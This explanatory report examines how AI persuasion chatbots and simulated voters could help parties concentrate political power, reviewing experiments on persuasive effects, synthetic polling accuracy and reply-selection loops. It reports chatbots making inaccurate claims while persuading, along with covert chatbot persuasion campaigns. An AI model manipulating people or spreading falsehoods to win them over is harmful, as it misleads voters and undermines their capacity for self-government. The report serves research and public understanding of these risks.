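# How AI persuasion and simulated opponents could concentrate political power

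## What the risk is and the steps it depends on

A political party or government can use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict how people will respond and to persuade them. Both uses could affect who holds power.

A governing party that wants to pass an unpopular pension reform could test versions of a speech on several thousand simulated voters and keep the one that loses the least support. It could rehearse a coalition deal against a simulated leader of the smaller party to find the smallest concession that leader would accept. It could also use chatbots to argue for the reform online with anyone willing to talk. Parties have long done similar work with focus groups, experienced advisers who know the other side, and volunteers on doorsteps. Some researchers worry that AI could do it so cheaply and so well, and on behalf of so few people, that the party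 would no longer have to fear defeat.

Parts of the example already happen. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists in the United States poll groups of AI agents, built by the company Aaru to resemble the voters of a given area, to guess how voters will react to an advertisement. The praise for the tool's accuracy comes from people who use it, so it is weak evidence. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes platforms whose bots imitate a candidate in text conversations with thousands of voters at once and collect data on what each voter wants.

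### How a language model stands in for a person

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next word given all the words so far. The model draws one word from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To get the probabilities, developers adjust the model until it predicts an enormous body of human writing well.

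To make such a program speak as someone else, a user only has to put a description of that person at the top of the text. If the description is of a retired nurse in a mill town and a question about pensions follows, the most likely continuation is roughly the answer that the model's training text would lead one to expect from such a woman. A synthetic respondent is a language model used in this way to answer as a member of the public with given characteristics. Counterpart model is a broader term for any AI system that someone has set up to predict or imitate how a particular person, party, government or group would respond, such as the simulated coalition partner in the example.

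A simulated person may not have fixed opinions. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object. The same presumably holds for a simulated voter. The nurse has no settled opinion on pensions for the operator to discover, and each answer is one draw from the range of opinions that fit the description. The model fills in whatever the description leaves out from patterns in its training text.

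A campaign may correctly predict that the nurse opposes the reform and still not know which sentence would win her over. To find out, it must predict how she would react to one sentence compared with another. That prediction is harder to check, because nobody can observe the same woman hearing both for the first time.

### The chain

For these tools to shift power into fewer hands, five things have to happen:

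1. Someone models the other side well enough for the predictions to be useful.
2. They use the model to choose a message or an offer that works better than the one they would have picked anyway.
3. The message reaches enough people, or the offer reaches whoever can accept it.
4. The result is an advantage that rivals cannot match, either by buying the same tools or by answering back.
5. They use that advantage to escape the checks on them, such as courts, legislatures, a free press and the next election.

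Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. Modelling fails if the simulated voters speak fluently but misrepresent real voters. In Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab recalls asking whether simulated focus groups give parties a closer view of their voters, and finding that the question had no yes-or-no answer.

Choosing what to say can fail even when the modelling succeeds, because an accurate model of a person may not reveal much about what would persuade her. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the best direct test of this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move at each turn. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at a time and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This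 added only about 2.3 points of agreement on a 100-point scale with openly available models, and about 0.6 with commercial ones. Giving the chatbot information about the individual added 0.4 points. However, that information was limited (a starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine demographic and political facts), so the test is weak evidence about a system that has read someone's messages for years.

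The risk also depends on exposure, the share of a population that receives a persuasive message or has a persuasive conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) draw on the political scientist John Zaller's account of opinion change, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments don't test whether people would receive the message, because they pay participants to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did test this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave people a general-purpose chatbot and, for some of them, instructed it to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. These users were paid to hold at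 least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third had encountered the topic. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to the platform, yet 40% still hadn't encountered the argument by the end of the eight weeks.

The biggest obstacle to mass persuasion is reaching the audience. This problem hardly arises in bargaining, because a party that wants one coalition partner to sign an agreement only has to persuade that partner, who is already negotiating with it.

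Even if the message reaches people and works, rivals can do the same. Axios cites a survey in which 64% of Republican political consultants used AI daily, against 49% of Democratic ones. That gap reflects caution more than lack of access, and parties tend to become less cautious after losing an election. A lasting advantage would more plausibly require that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat even champion debaters at changing minds by text, and they warn that such contests could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. However, in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reply-picking method made a small, freely available model as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. If that pattern holds for newer systems, persuasion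 will be hard to monopolise.

A party that has won a large majority through persuasion still faces judges, an opposition, and a public that can act together when it has common knowledge (everyone knows that something is wrong, and knows that the others know it). The last step is weakening these checks through persuasion and deal-making. No experiment has tested whether that is possible, so any answer relies on argument and historical analogy.

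All five steps have to hold, so the outcome is less likely than the individual steps suggest. If each step had an even chance of holding once the previous ones had held, all five would hold about one time in thirty-two. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real odds. They would differ between countries and depend on who is acting. A government that already controls the broadcasters, for example, can reach people much more easily than an opposition party can.

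### What counts as power concentration

Power concentration here means a lasting shift of political control to fewer people, who become harder to check or remove. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, starts from Max Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance. It counts concentration as extreme only if AI helps a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The broader definition used here matters because it includes cases far short of that extreme, such as a governing party making itself irremovable in one mid-sized country.

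Winning an election does not meet even the lower bar, because the new group gets control for a term and the losers keep their seats, their newspapers and their chance of winning next time. Ordinary campaigning doesn't meet it either, however slick or well funded, as long as others can reply and voters can vote the winner out. The test for any use of AI is whether the losers could still remove the winners afterwards.

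It can be hard to tell from outside whether political power has become concentrated. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought sketches a future United States in which elections continue but matter less and less, because biased AI systems help pick the candidates and a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. Hadshar expects this to come about more through turning public opinion against opponents and striking strategic deals than through robot armies. This is a scenario, not a forecast backed by evidence, but it illustrates why the survival of elections would not by itself show that power had stayed dispersed.

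In the cases this report covers, the AI does what its operators want, and the risk comes from the operators. An AI system that seizes power for itself, pursuing goals that no human wanted it to have, is a separate problem. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the two problems separately but notes that some of the same dynamics could drive both. Making AI reliably obedient would help prevent AI from seizing power, but it could increase the risk from operators.

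### Where the worry comes from

Twentieth-century governments sent much the same propaganda to whole populations through print, film and radio. With microtargeting, campaigns used data about people to decide who should see which message. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which the 2016 Trump campaign worked with the firm Cambridge Analytica to exploit voters' social media data. The public learned only afterwards how much the campaign had relied on digital advertising. Chatbots then made it possible to hold a separate conversation with each voter. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early statement of the concern, describes personalised persuasion at scale as a potential "dramatic force multiplier" that could remove nearly all humans from the work of persuading.

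A second line of writing, on how small groups might use AI to take power, appeared in 2025. Its fullest treatment is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Persuasion plays a supporting part in this work. 80,000 Hours classes AI-run lobbying and manipulation as "epistemic interference", meaning damage to people's ability to understand events and coordinate, and judges that it probably would not produce extreme concentration of power by itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees a larger role for persuasion in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks that much more powerful models, present in people's lives for months or years, could essentially brainwash many or most of them, and that a "virtual Bismarck" could advise a leader on strategy. He counts AI companies among the actors to worry about. His evidence on brainwashing is reports of "AI psychosis" and of people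 with AI girlfriends. These reports show that chatbots can have a strong hold on some users, but fall far short of showing that AI could brainwash most of a population.

This literature is young and its authors overlap. Hadshar, for example, also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. Agreement among these publications should therefore count for less than their number suggests.

### Reading a persuasive effect

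The experiments on persuasion provide much stronger evidence, but the units of their results are easy to misread. A persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between people exposed to persuasion and a comparable group who were not. The comparison group is essential because some people change their answer when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

Percentage points are the simpler unit. If 40 of every 100 people in the comparison group support a measure and 45 of every 100 in the persuaded group do, the effect is 5 percentage points. Some researchers also use the unit for changes on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. An average rise of 10 on that scale could mean that everyone agreed slightly more or that a few people moved from one end to the other. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. In the first of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues,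 AI moved average agreement by about 13 points. Across their first two studies, 48% of the people who had started out opposed ended up in support after talking to the AI. Both figures are correct, but the second looks much more dramatic, partly because it includes people who would have changed sides anyway.

A standard deviation measures how widely a group's answers spread around their average, which lets researchers compare surveys that use different questions. Velez and colleagues report that one openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift that size would take someone from the exact middle past another 14% of the population. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take the same person past about 1%.

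When the researchers treated one survey question as a yes-or-no vote, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign shifted it by 1, with a margin of error that includes zero. The open conversation's effect was about ten times as large as the covert campaign's in standard deviations and about twenty times as large in votes. The two ratios differ because the number of votes that change depends on how many people were close to the dividing line between yes and no.

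The 0.034 average includes the 40% of users who never encountered the argument. If the campaign had no effect on them, its effect on everyone else was roughly 0.057, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. So the covert campaign was weaker partly because it missed people, and partly because a few passing remarks persuade less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

The same calculation, run forwards, estimates the electoral effect of a laboratory result. If 5% of a country's voters talk to a chatbot that shifts the vote among them by 10 percentage points, the vote across the whole electorate shifts by half a point. In a two-party race, that would overturn a lead of less than one point.

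## Simulated voters and how well they predict real ones

Developers can use four main techniques, alone or together, to build simulated voters on which a party can test its pension speech.

### How synthetic respondents are made

The cheapest technique is a persona prompt, a description like that of the retired nurse. It may be only a few lines long, giving age, sex, race, schooling, income and party. To test a message, the user adds a text for that person to react to and questions to answer (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, 2025).

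A digital twin starts from much more information about one real individual. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, into a language model's prompt and asked it to answer new questions as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) instead used questionnaires, in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that both studies collected this material specifically to build twins. A campaign is more likely to have a voter file and some canvassing notes.

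Builders can also fine-tune the model by training it further on real people's answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the model had never seen, its predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning.

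The last technique, weighting, adjusts the simulated sample to match the makeup of the electorate, as pollsters do with real samples. If pensioners make up 20% of the simulated sample but 30% of voters, each pensioner's answer counts one and a half times.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these steps. The researchers drew 1,000 people from US census records, which gave each simulated voter a real person's age, race, income and location. Census records don't include politics, so the researchers used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews to guess each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 was then given each profile and produced a probability for every possible answer, such as 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know.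 The researchers weighted the results to match census and survey totals. The system still depends on ordinary polling, and the interviews alone would cost about $65,000 to $70,000.

### Three different predictions

Calling simulated voters accurate can mean three things. They might correctly predict average opinion, such as the share of the public that supports a pension reform. They might predict one person's answer, such as whether a particular nurse supports the reform. Or they might predict a message's persuasive effect, such as how many percentage points a speech adds to support for the reform.

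A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. Suppose half a town supports the reform. A model that assigned opinions by coin toss would get the average roughly right but about half the individuals wrong. If the speech then raises real support from 50% to 53%, a model that predicts a rise from 60% to 63% overstates support by ten points both times but gets the effect of the speech exactly right, because the two errors cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other. A model that predicts 50% both times is much closer on the average but wrongly predicts that the speech has no effect.

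A campaign cares most about how a message changes voters' views, because the message is what it can control. Ordinary polls can already measure public opinion, and a party rarely needs to know what one particular voter thinks, but it usually can't afford to test two hundred drafts on real people. Choosing a draft only requires knowing which ones work better, while deciding how much to spend on it also requires knowing how much better it works.

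### Predicting the average

In an early success in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and asked how each had voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a 90% match with their real votes. American votes are easy to guess from a few political facts, which makes this result less impressive. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in which party people plan to support for Congress. The model's training text may also have covered the elections, in which case some of its success came from memorization.

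Morris and colleagues found limits to this approach when they tested their system on 16 questions. It came within 1.8 points of real surveys on voting for Congress and 2.1 on approval of Donald Trump, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would come. But it was off by 11 points on a question about a budget trade-off and by about 10 on support for a third-party candidate. The average error was 6.6 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Chance errors cancel out in a larger real poll, but the model repeats the same mistakes for every simulated person added.

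The fairest way to test simulated voters is to forecast an election that hasn't happened yet. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, Verasight used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to forecast 14 competitive US Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of voter traits, adjusted to match the 2024 result and newer figures on party allegiance. It then compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same date and with preliminary returns.

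| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error measures the typical miss but gives extra weight to large ones. It is the square root of the average squared miss across races. For example, misses of 2 and 10 points have an average of 6 but a root-mean-square error of 7.2. Each miss is the error in the predicted margin between the two main candidates, so an 8.3-point miss puts each candidate's share of the vote out by about 4 points.

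Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find that synthetic ones are worse, but the gap in its own figures looks fairly small. Part of each method's error is a lean in the same direction in every state. Without that lean, the typical miss would be about 6.0 points for the synthetic voters and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference of that size could easily be luck. But some of the synthetic forecast's accuracy came from the 2024 result, which Verasight had built into it, rather than from the language model.

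An academic study of the same midterms erred in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026, in *PS: Political Science & Politics*) gave its personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read, then took them through the stages of thought that a survey respondent is supposed to go through. For the House of Representatives, the simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. If the House polls leaned Republican by as much as the Senate polls did, the simulation would have missed the actual result by nearer 6 points than 10.

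One simulation leaned Republican and the other Democratic, so a campaign can't assume that simulated voters lean in a known direction and correct for it. The size and direction of the error seem to depend on the model and on how the builder wrote the voter profiles.

### Predicting one person

Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that their interview-based agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This comparison allows for the answers that people themselves change from week to week, which nobody could predict. It also means that the agents gave the right answer less than 85% of the time. The *Twin-2K-500* twins, for example, gave the right answer about 72% of the time. Dividing that by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers gives 88%,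 which implies that the rate was about 82%.

Most of this accuracy doesn't require a long interview. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that Park's agents scored 0.83 with a two-hour interview and 0.74 with only demographic facts, where 1 means matching a person's answers as well as that person did when asked again. In economic games, where people make choices about money instead of giving opinions, the agents scored only 0.66.

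Accuracy can also look high when a twin contains no information about its human. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees is right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore also check correlation, which is 1 if the twins rank people exactly as their real answers do and 0 if there is no relationship. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) made a large comparison of this kind, using twins' and their humans' answers to the same new questions across many subjects. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler twins of 341 people, built from demographic facts and personality scores, which are closer to what a campaign might have. Each twin was asked how far it believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. The best of the 12 models reached a correlation of only 0.31 with the real answers. Gupta (2026) reports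 in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a new study also found that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people behind them.

Poor predictions about individual voters are a serious problem for a campaign that wants to write to each voter separately, but they matter much less to one choosing a single speech for everyone.

### Predicting a change of mind

The results on changes of opinion are more encouraging for campaigns. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments and had GPT-4 simulate people who had seen each message and people who hadn't. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

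A larger version of the study has since appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and the predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of ordinary people. Predicted and actual effects remained highly correlated for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain most of the success. However, the predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in an account of the paper. If a simulation predicted that a speech would gain a party four points, the party could expect a gain of about two.

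The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically test many messages aimed at the same outcome. This is closer to how a campaign compares drafts. GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with the results here, but they were still about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts. A party with excellent advisers might therefore gain more speed than insight, while a small party without them could gain both. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

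A campaign can only choose among the drafts it has, so its gain from choosing well also depends on how much they differ. Suppose it has ten drafts whose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Picking the best with perfect foresight would gain about 1.5 points over picking at random. The expected gain is proportional to the correlation between predicted and true effects, so it would be about 1.3 points at a correlation of 0.85 and 0.6 at 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the modest gains that Hackenburg and colleagues got from a model that selected persuasive replies.

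Campaigns that want to tailor messages to different groups need to know how a message's effect varies between, say, young renters and retired homeowners. Statisticians call such differences interactions. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, in which the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The evidence is therefore stronger for using simulated voters to choose one message for everyone than for using them to tailor messages.

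Survey experiments also measure what people report, which may differ from what they do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested language models on 276 experiments on behaviour in ordinary life. The models predicted about 78% of the outcomes correctly, but they did worse on complex social issues, which many political messages are about.

Simulated people may also change their minds too easily. In the experiment by Proma and colleagues, each twin saw the same opinions from other people that its human had seen and could then change its answer. The twins generally changed their answers more than the humans did, and in 11 of the 12 models they followed the people around them more closely. Whether a human changed their mind was only weakly related to whether their twin did. The polling company Ipsos saw something similar during a British general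 election. In its *Marginal Moments*, four out of five AI personas switched to a new party after reading statements by local candidates, a result few candidates see when canvassing real voters.

### Where the simulations fail

Simulated people often disagree with each other too little. James Bisbee and colleagues showed in 2024 that synthetic answers to the American National Election Studies varied far less than the real ones, even though the averages were fairly close. They also compared how people's traits related to their opinions in the synthetic and real answers. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), 48% of these relationships differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those ran in the opposite direction. A campaign that relied on synthetic answers could target the wrong people.

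Morris and colleagues' system made Republicans too left-wing and Democrats too right-wing, with average errors of 11.7 and 13.8 points respectively. These errors partly cancelled out in the national figures, so the overall error was lower, at 6.6 points. On a question about housing rules, their first version had exaggerated differences instead of flattening them. It overstated support for both sides, put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. This may be because the first version asked the model to predict each person's answer, while the later one asked for probabilities.

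Errors are often larger for minorities. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that simulated opinions were much more accurate for majority groups, especially white Americans. In the first Verasight study, results for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average, and errors for some small groups reached 30 points. A model trained on less text by members of a group, or mostly on what others wrote about them, will tend to fill the gaps with stereotypes.

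The models' answers also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. When Schröder and colleagues slightly changed 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, the models' ratings matched people's significantly less well, possibly because the models' training data included the original scenarios or discussions of them. This is a particular problem for message testing, because two drafts of a speech may differ by only a few words, and the model may not predict how voters would react to those words.

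Changing the model can affect the results even more than changing the prompt's wording. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, an early comparison, found average errors ranging from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. Bisbee's team got different results from the same prompt over three months. A campaign that tracks simulated opinion week by week could therefore mistake the effect of a software update for a change in voters' opinions.

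Finally, simulated voters become outdated, so they are least reliable right after a debate or scandal, when a campaign most wants a quick reading of opinion. The largest error Morris and colleagues recorded, 12.8 points, was on a question about how much people had heard about the US operation in Venezuela, which took place after GPT-5.4's training data ended. Giving each persona the latest news made most answers worse, because the personas all reacted to the briefing in much the same way. Fine-tuning on fresh survey answers might work better, but the campaign would first have to run the survey.

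### When a party should trust them

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for parties that want to use simulated focus groups, starting with the party's purpose. They rule out simulation for understanding how voters form their views, because the evidence for that is a real group's arguments, silences and changes of mind. Simulation can help a party compare messages or test a plan against possible attacks, but the more serious a mistake would be, the more evidence from real people the party needs.

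| Use | Evidence that Novelli and colleagues require |
|---|---|
| Generating ideas for internal discussion | Simulated voters are enough, even ones made from simple prompts |
| Reversible decisions, such as allocating staff | A simulation built on real data, preferably corrected by quick checks with real people |
| Paid advertising, targeting and other high-stakes uses | A simulation corrected by real people may suggest what to test, but only live groups or experiments can justify going ahead |
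| Learning how voters form their views | A human focus group, with AI only as an assistant |

They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign that has three messages. The simulated voters prefer message A, then B, and show little interest in C. Real swing voters respond most strongly to B and doubt A for reasons the simulation missed. The party chooses B, uses simulated groups to look for weak points an opponent might attack, and tests the revised message on real people before buying advertisements. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Novelli says that some decisions, for example whether to enter an alliance, are too risky to base on simulated voters. By that standard, the party with the pension reform could use simulated voters to shorten its list of speeches but not to choose its coalition partner.

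The rules fit the evidence fairly well, since simulations have done best at ranking messages. It is harder to say whether parties would follow them. Novelli and colleagues warn that factions could rerun a simulation until it produced the answer they wanted, and that party staff could lose their skill at interpreting real voters. They would also ban parties from simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, using simulations to discourage targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation on simulated audiences. They admit that these bans would need enforcing, and a party in a close race would be tempted to ignore them.

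Campaigns were experimenting with simulated voters well before these rules existed. A strategist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) said he had run synthetic focus groups and polls the year before, in which simulated swing voters and Trump supporters discussed whether Trump should run again. He found their answers "indistinguishable from real people", but this shows little beyond their fluency. Companies now sell such simulations, including Aaru, which Republican strategists use, and Electric Twin. Electric Twin's co-founder, quoted in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, describes the task as taking data on perhaps 5,000 people and predicting how they would answer another question.

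Campaigns are also collecting material through their texting bots that could improve such simulations. They already use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Thousands of these conversations would give a party data more like Park's interviews than a voter file is, though people who answer political texts are hardly typical voters.

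Outsiders know little about how well the commercial products work. Verasight believes its Senate forecast may be the first public test of a high-quality system on an election that hadn't yet happened, but it tested Verasight's own system, not one that campaigns buy.

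## What makes AI persuasive in experiments

A chatbot can choose its words after reading each reply, whereas a party that tests its pension speech on simulated voters has to settle on the wording before anyone hears it. Researchers have tested how well chatbots persuade tens of thousands of people, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the usual experiment, people rate how far they agree with a political statement, discuss it by text with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chats about something non-political or has no conversation.

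### Choosing the best of several replies

In the reply-picking method used in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the system considers several possible replies at every turn. A second model predicts how far each reply would move the person's opinion, given the conversation so far, and the system sends the one with the largest predicted effect.

The second model counts as a counterpart model because it models the audience, even though it produces a score rather than speaking as a person. It learned how British survey-takers in general respond. Its only information about an individual was what that person had typed, unless the researchers also gave it facts about them.

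As with drafts of a speech, the gain depends on how accurate the predictions are and how much the candidates differ. If the true effects of the replies follow a bell curve, the best of 12 lies on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9, so each extra reply adds less than the one before. If a model writes twelve nearly identical replies, picking the best one gains little. The researchers suspect that the loop added so much less to commercial models because their developers had already trained them to answer consistently, which makes their replies more alike.

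The test may understate how persuasive a selection loop can make an AI, because every candidate reply in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy. A system that could also switch between telling a story and citing statistics would have more varied replies to choose from.

### What adds persuasion, and how much

The same project compared the loop with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. On average, the chatbots moved agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

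| Change to the chatbot | Points added |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Selection loop, openly available models | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
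| Selection loop, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the individual | 0.4 |
| Further training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive, which limits the head start that size gives the few organisations able to build them. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both of those are probably much larger. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between the two versions added more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company could keep such a training method secret, but the selection loop is easy to copy, and it raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9.

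The researchers also gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the chatbots to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two approaches that depend heavily on understanding the listener did worse than just telling the chatbots to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging.

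The more persuasive versions made more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and 75% among models that had been through their developers' own training. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and roughly 30% of them would be inaccurate.

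### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 chatbot claims as accurate. But the most persuasive versions were often the least accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The selection loop also lowered the accuracy of the openly available models by about two percentage points.

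False claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became, if anything, slightly less persuasive. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a chatbot told to produce twenty-odd facts in nine minutes runs short of true ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, since training models to imitate successful conversations made them about five percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive.

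Audiences are unlikely to notice the errors or be less persuaded because of them. In the 2026 experiments that set AI against expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones. Whether persuasive AI is truthful therefore depends mainly on whoever builds and runs it.

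### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People often have firmer views about who should lead their country than about a particular policy. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues that tested whether chatbots could shift those views during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured its candidate and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. The pattern was similar in Canada and Poland.

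The chatbots were more persuasive when they used evidence about policy than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. Although the researchers instructed the chatbots to stick to facts, those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn in a commentary on the study that AI persuasion could end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on guard. The study also measured voting intentions rather than votes.

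*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the kind of advertisements campaigns already buy, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state residents pay, a video advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On a $15 minimum wage, the chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points. The matching advertisement failed to play, so the researchers used an estimate of 5.9 points, adjusted from an earlier study.

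The chatbots had much more time to persuade people than the advertisements, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The advertisements may well have been more persuasive per minute, which matters to a campaign because it has to win every minute of people's attention.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. Developers have since released stronger models, so the ranking is out of date. A gap of several points between rival companies' best models would still matter to a campaign that could get only the weaker one.

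The same experiments complicate the finding that facts persuade, because telling a chatbot to use more facts did not reliably make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused the 2025 experiments' instructions to argue with information and found no benefit overall. The instructions raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. In 4,790 conversations, heavy use of named sources and numbers had no clear relationship with changes of opinion. Urging people to do something, such as contact a representative, had the strongest relationship. This is weak evidence that urging action changes opinions, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone it has already persuaded.

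### AI against expert persuaders

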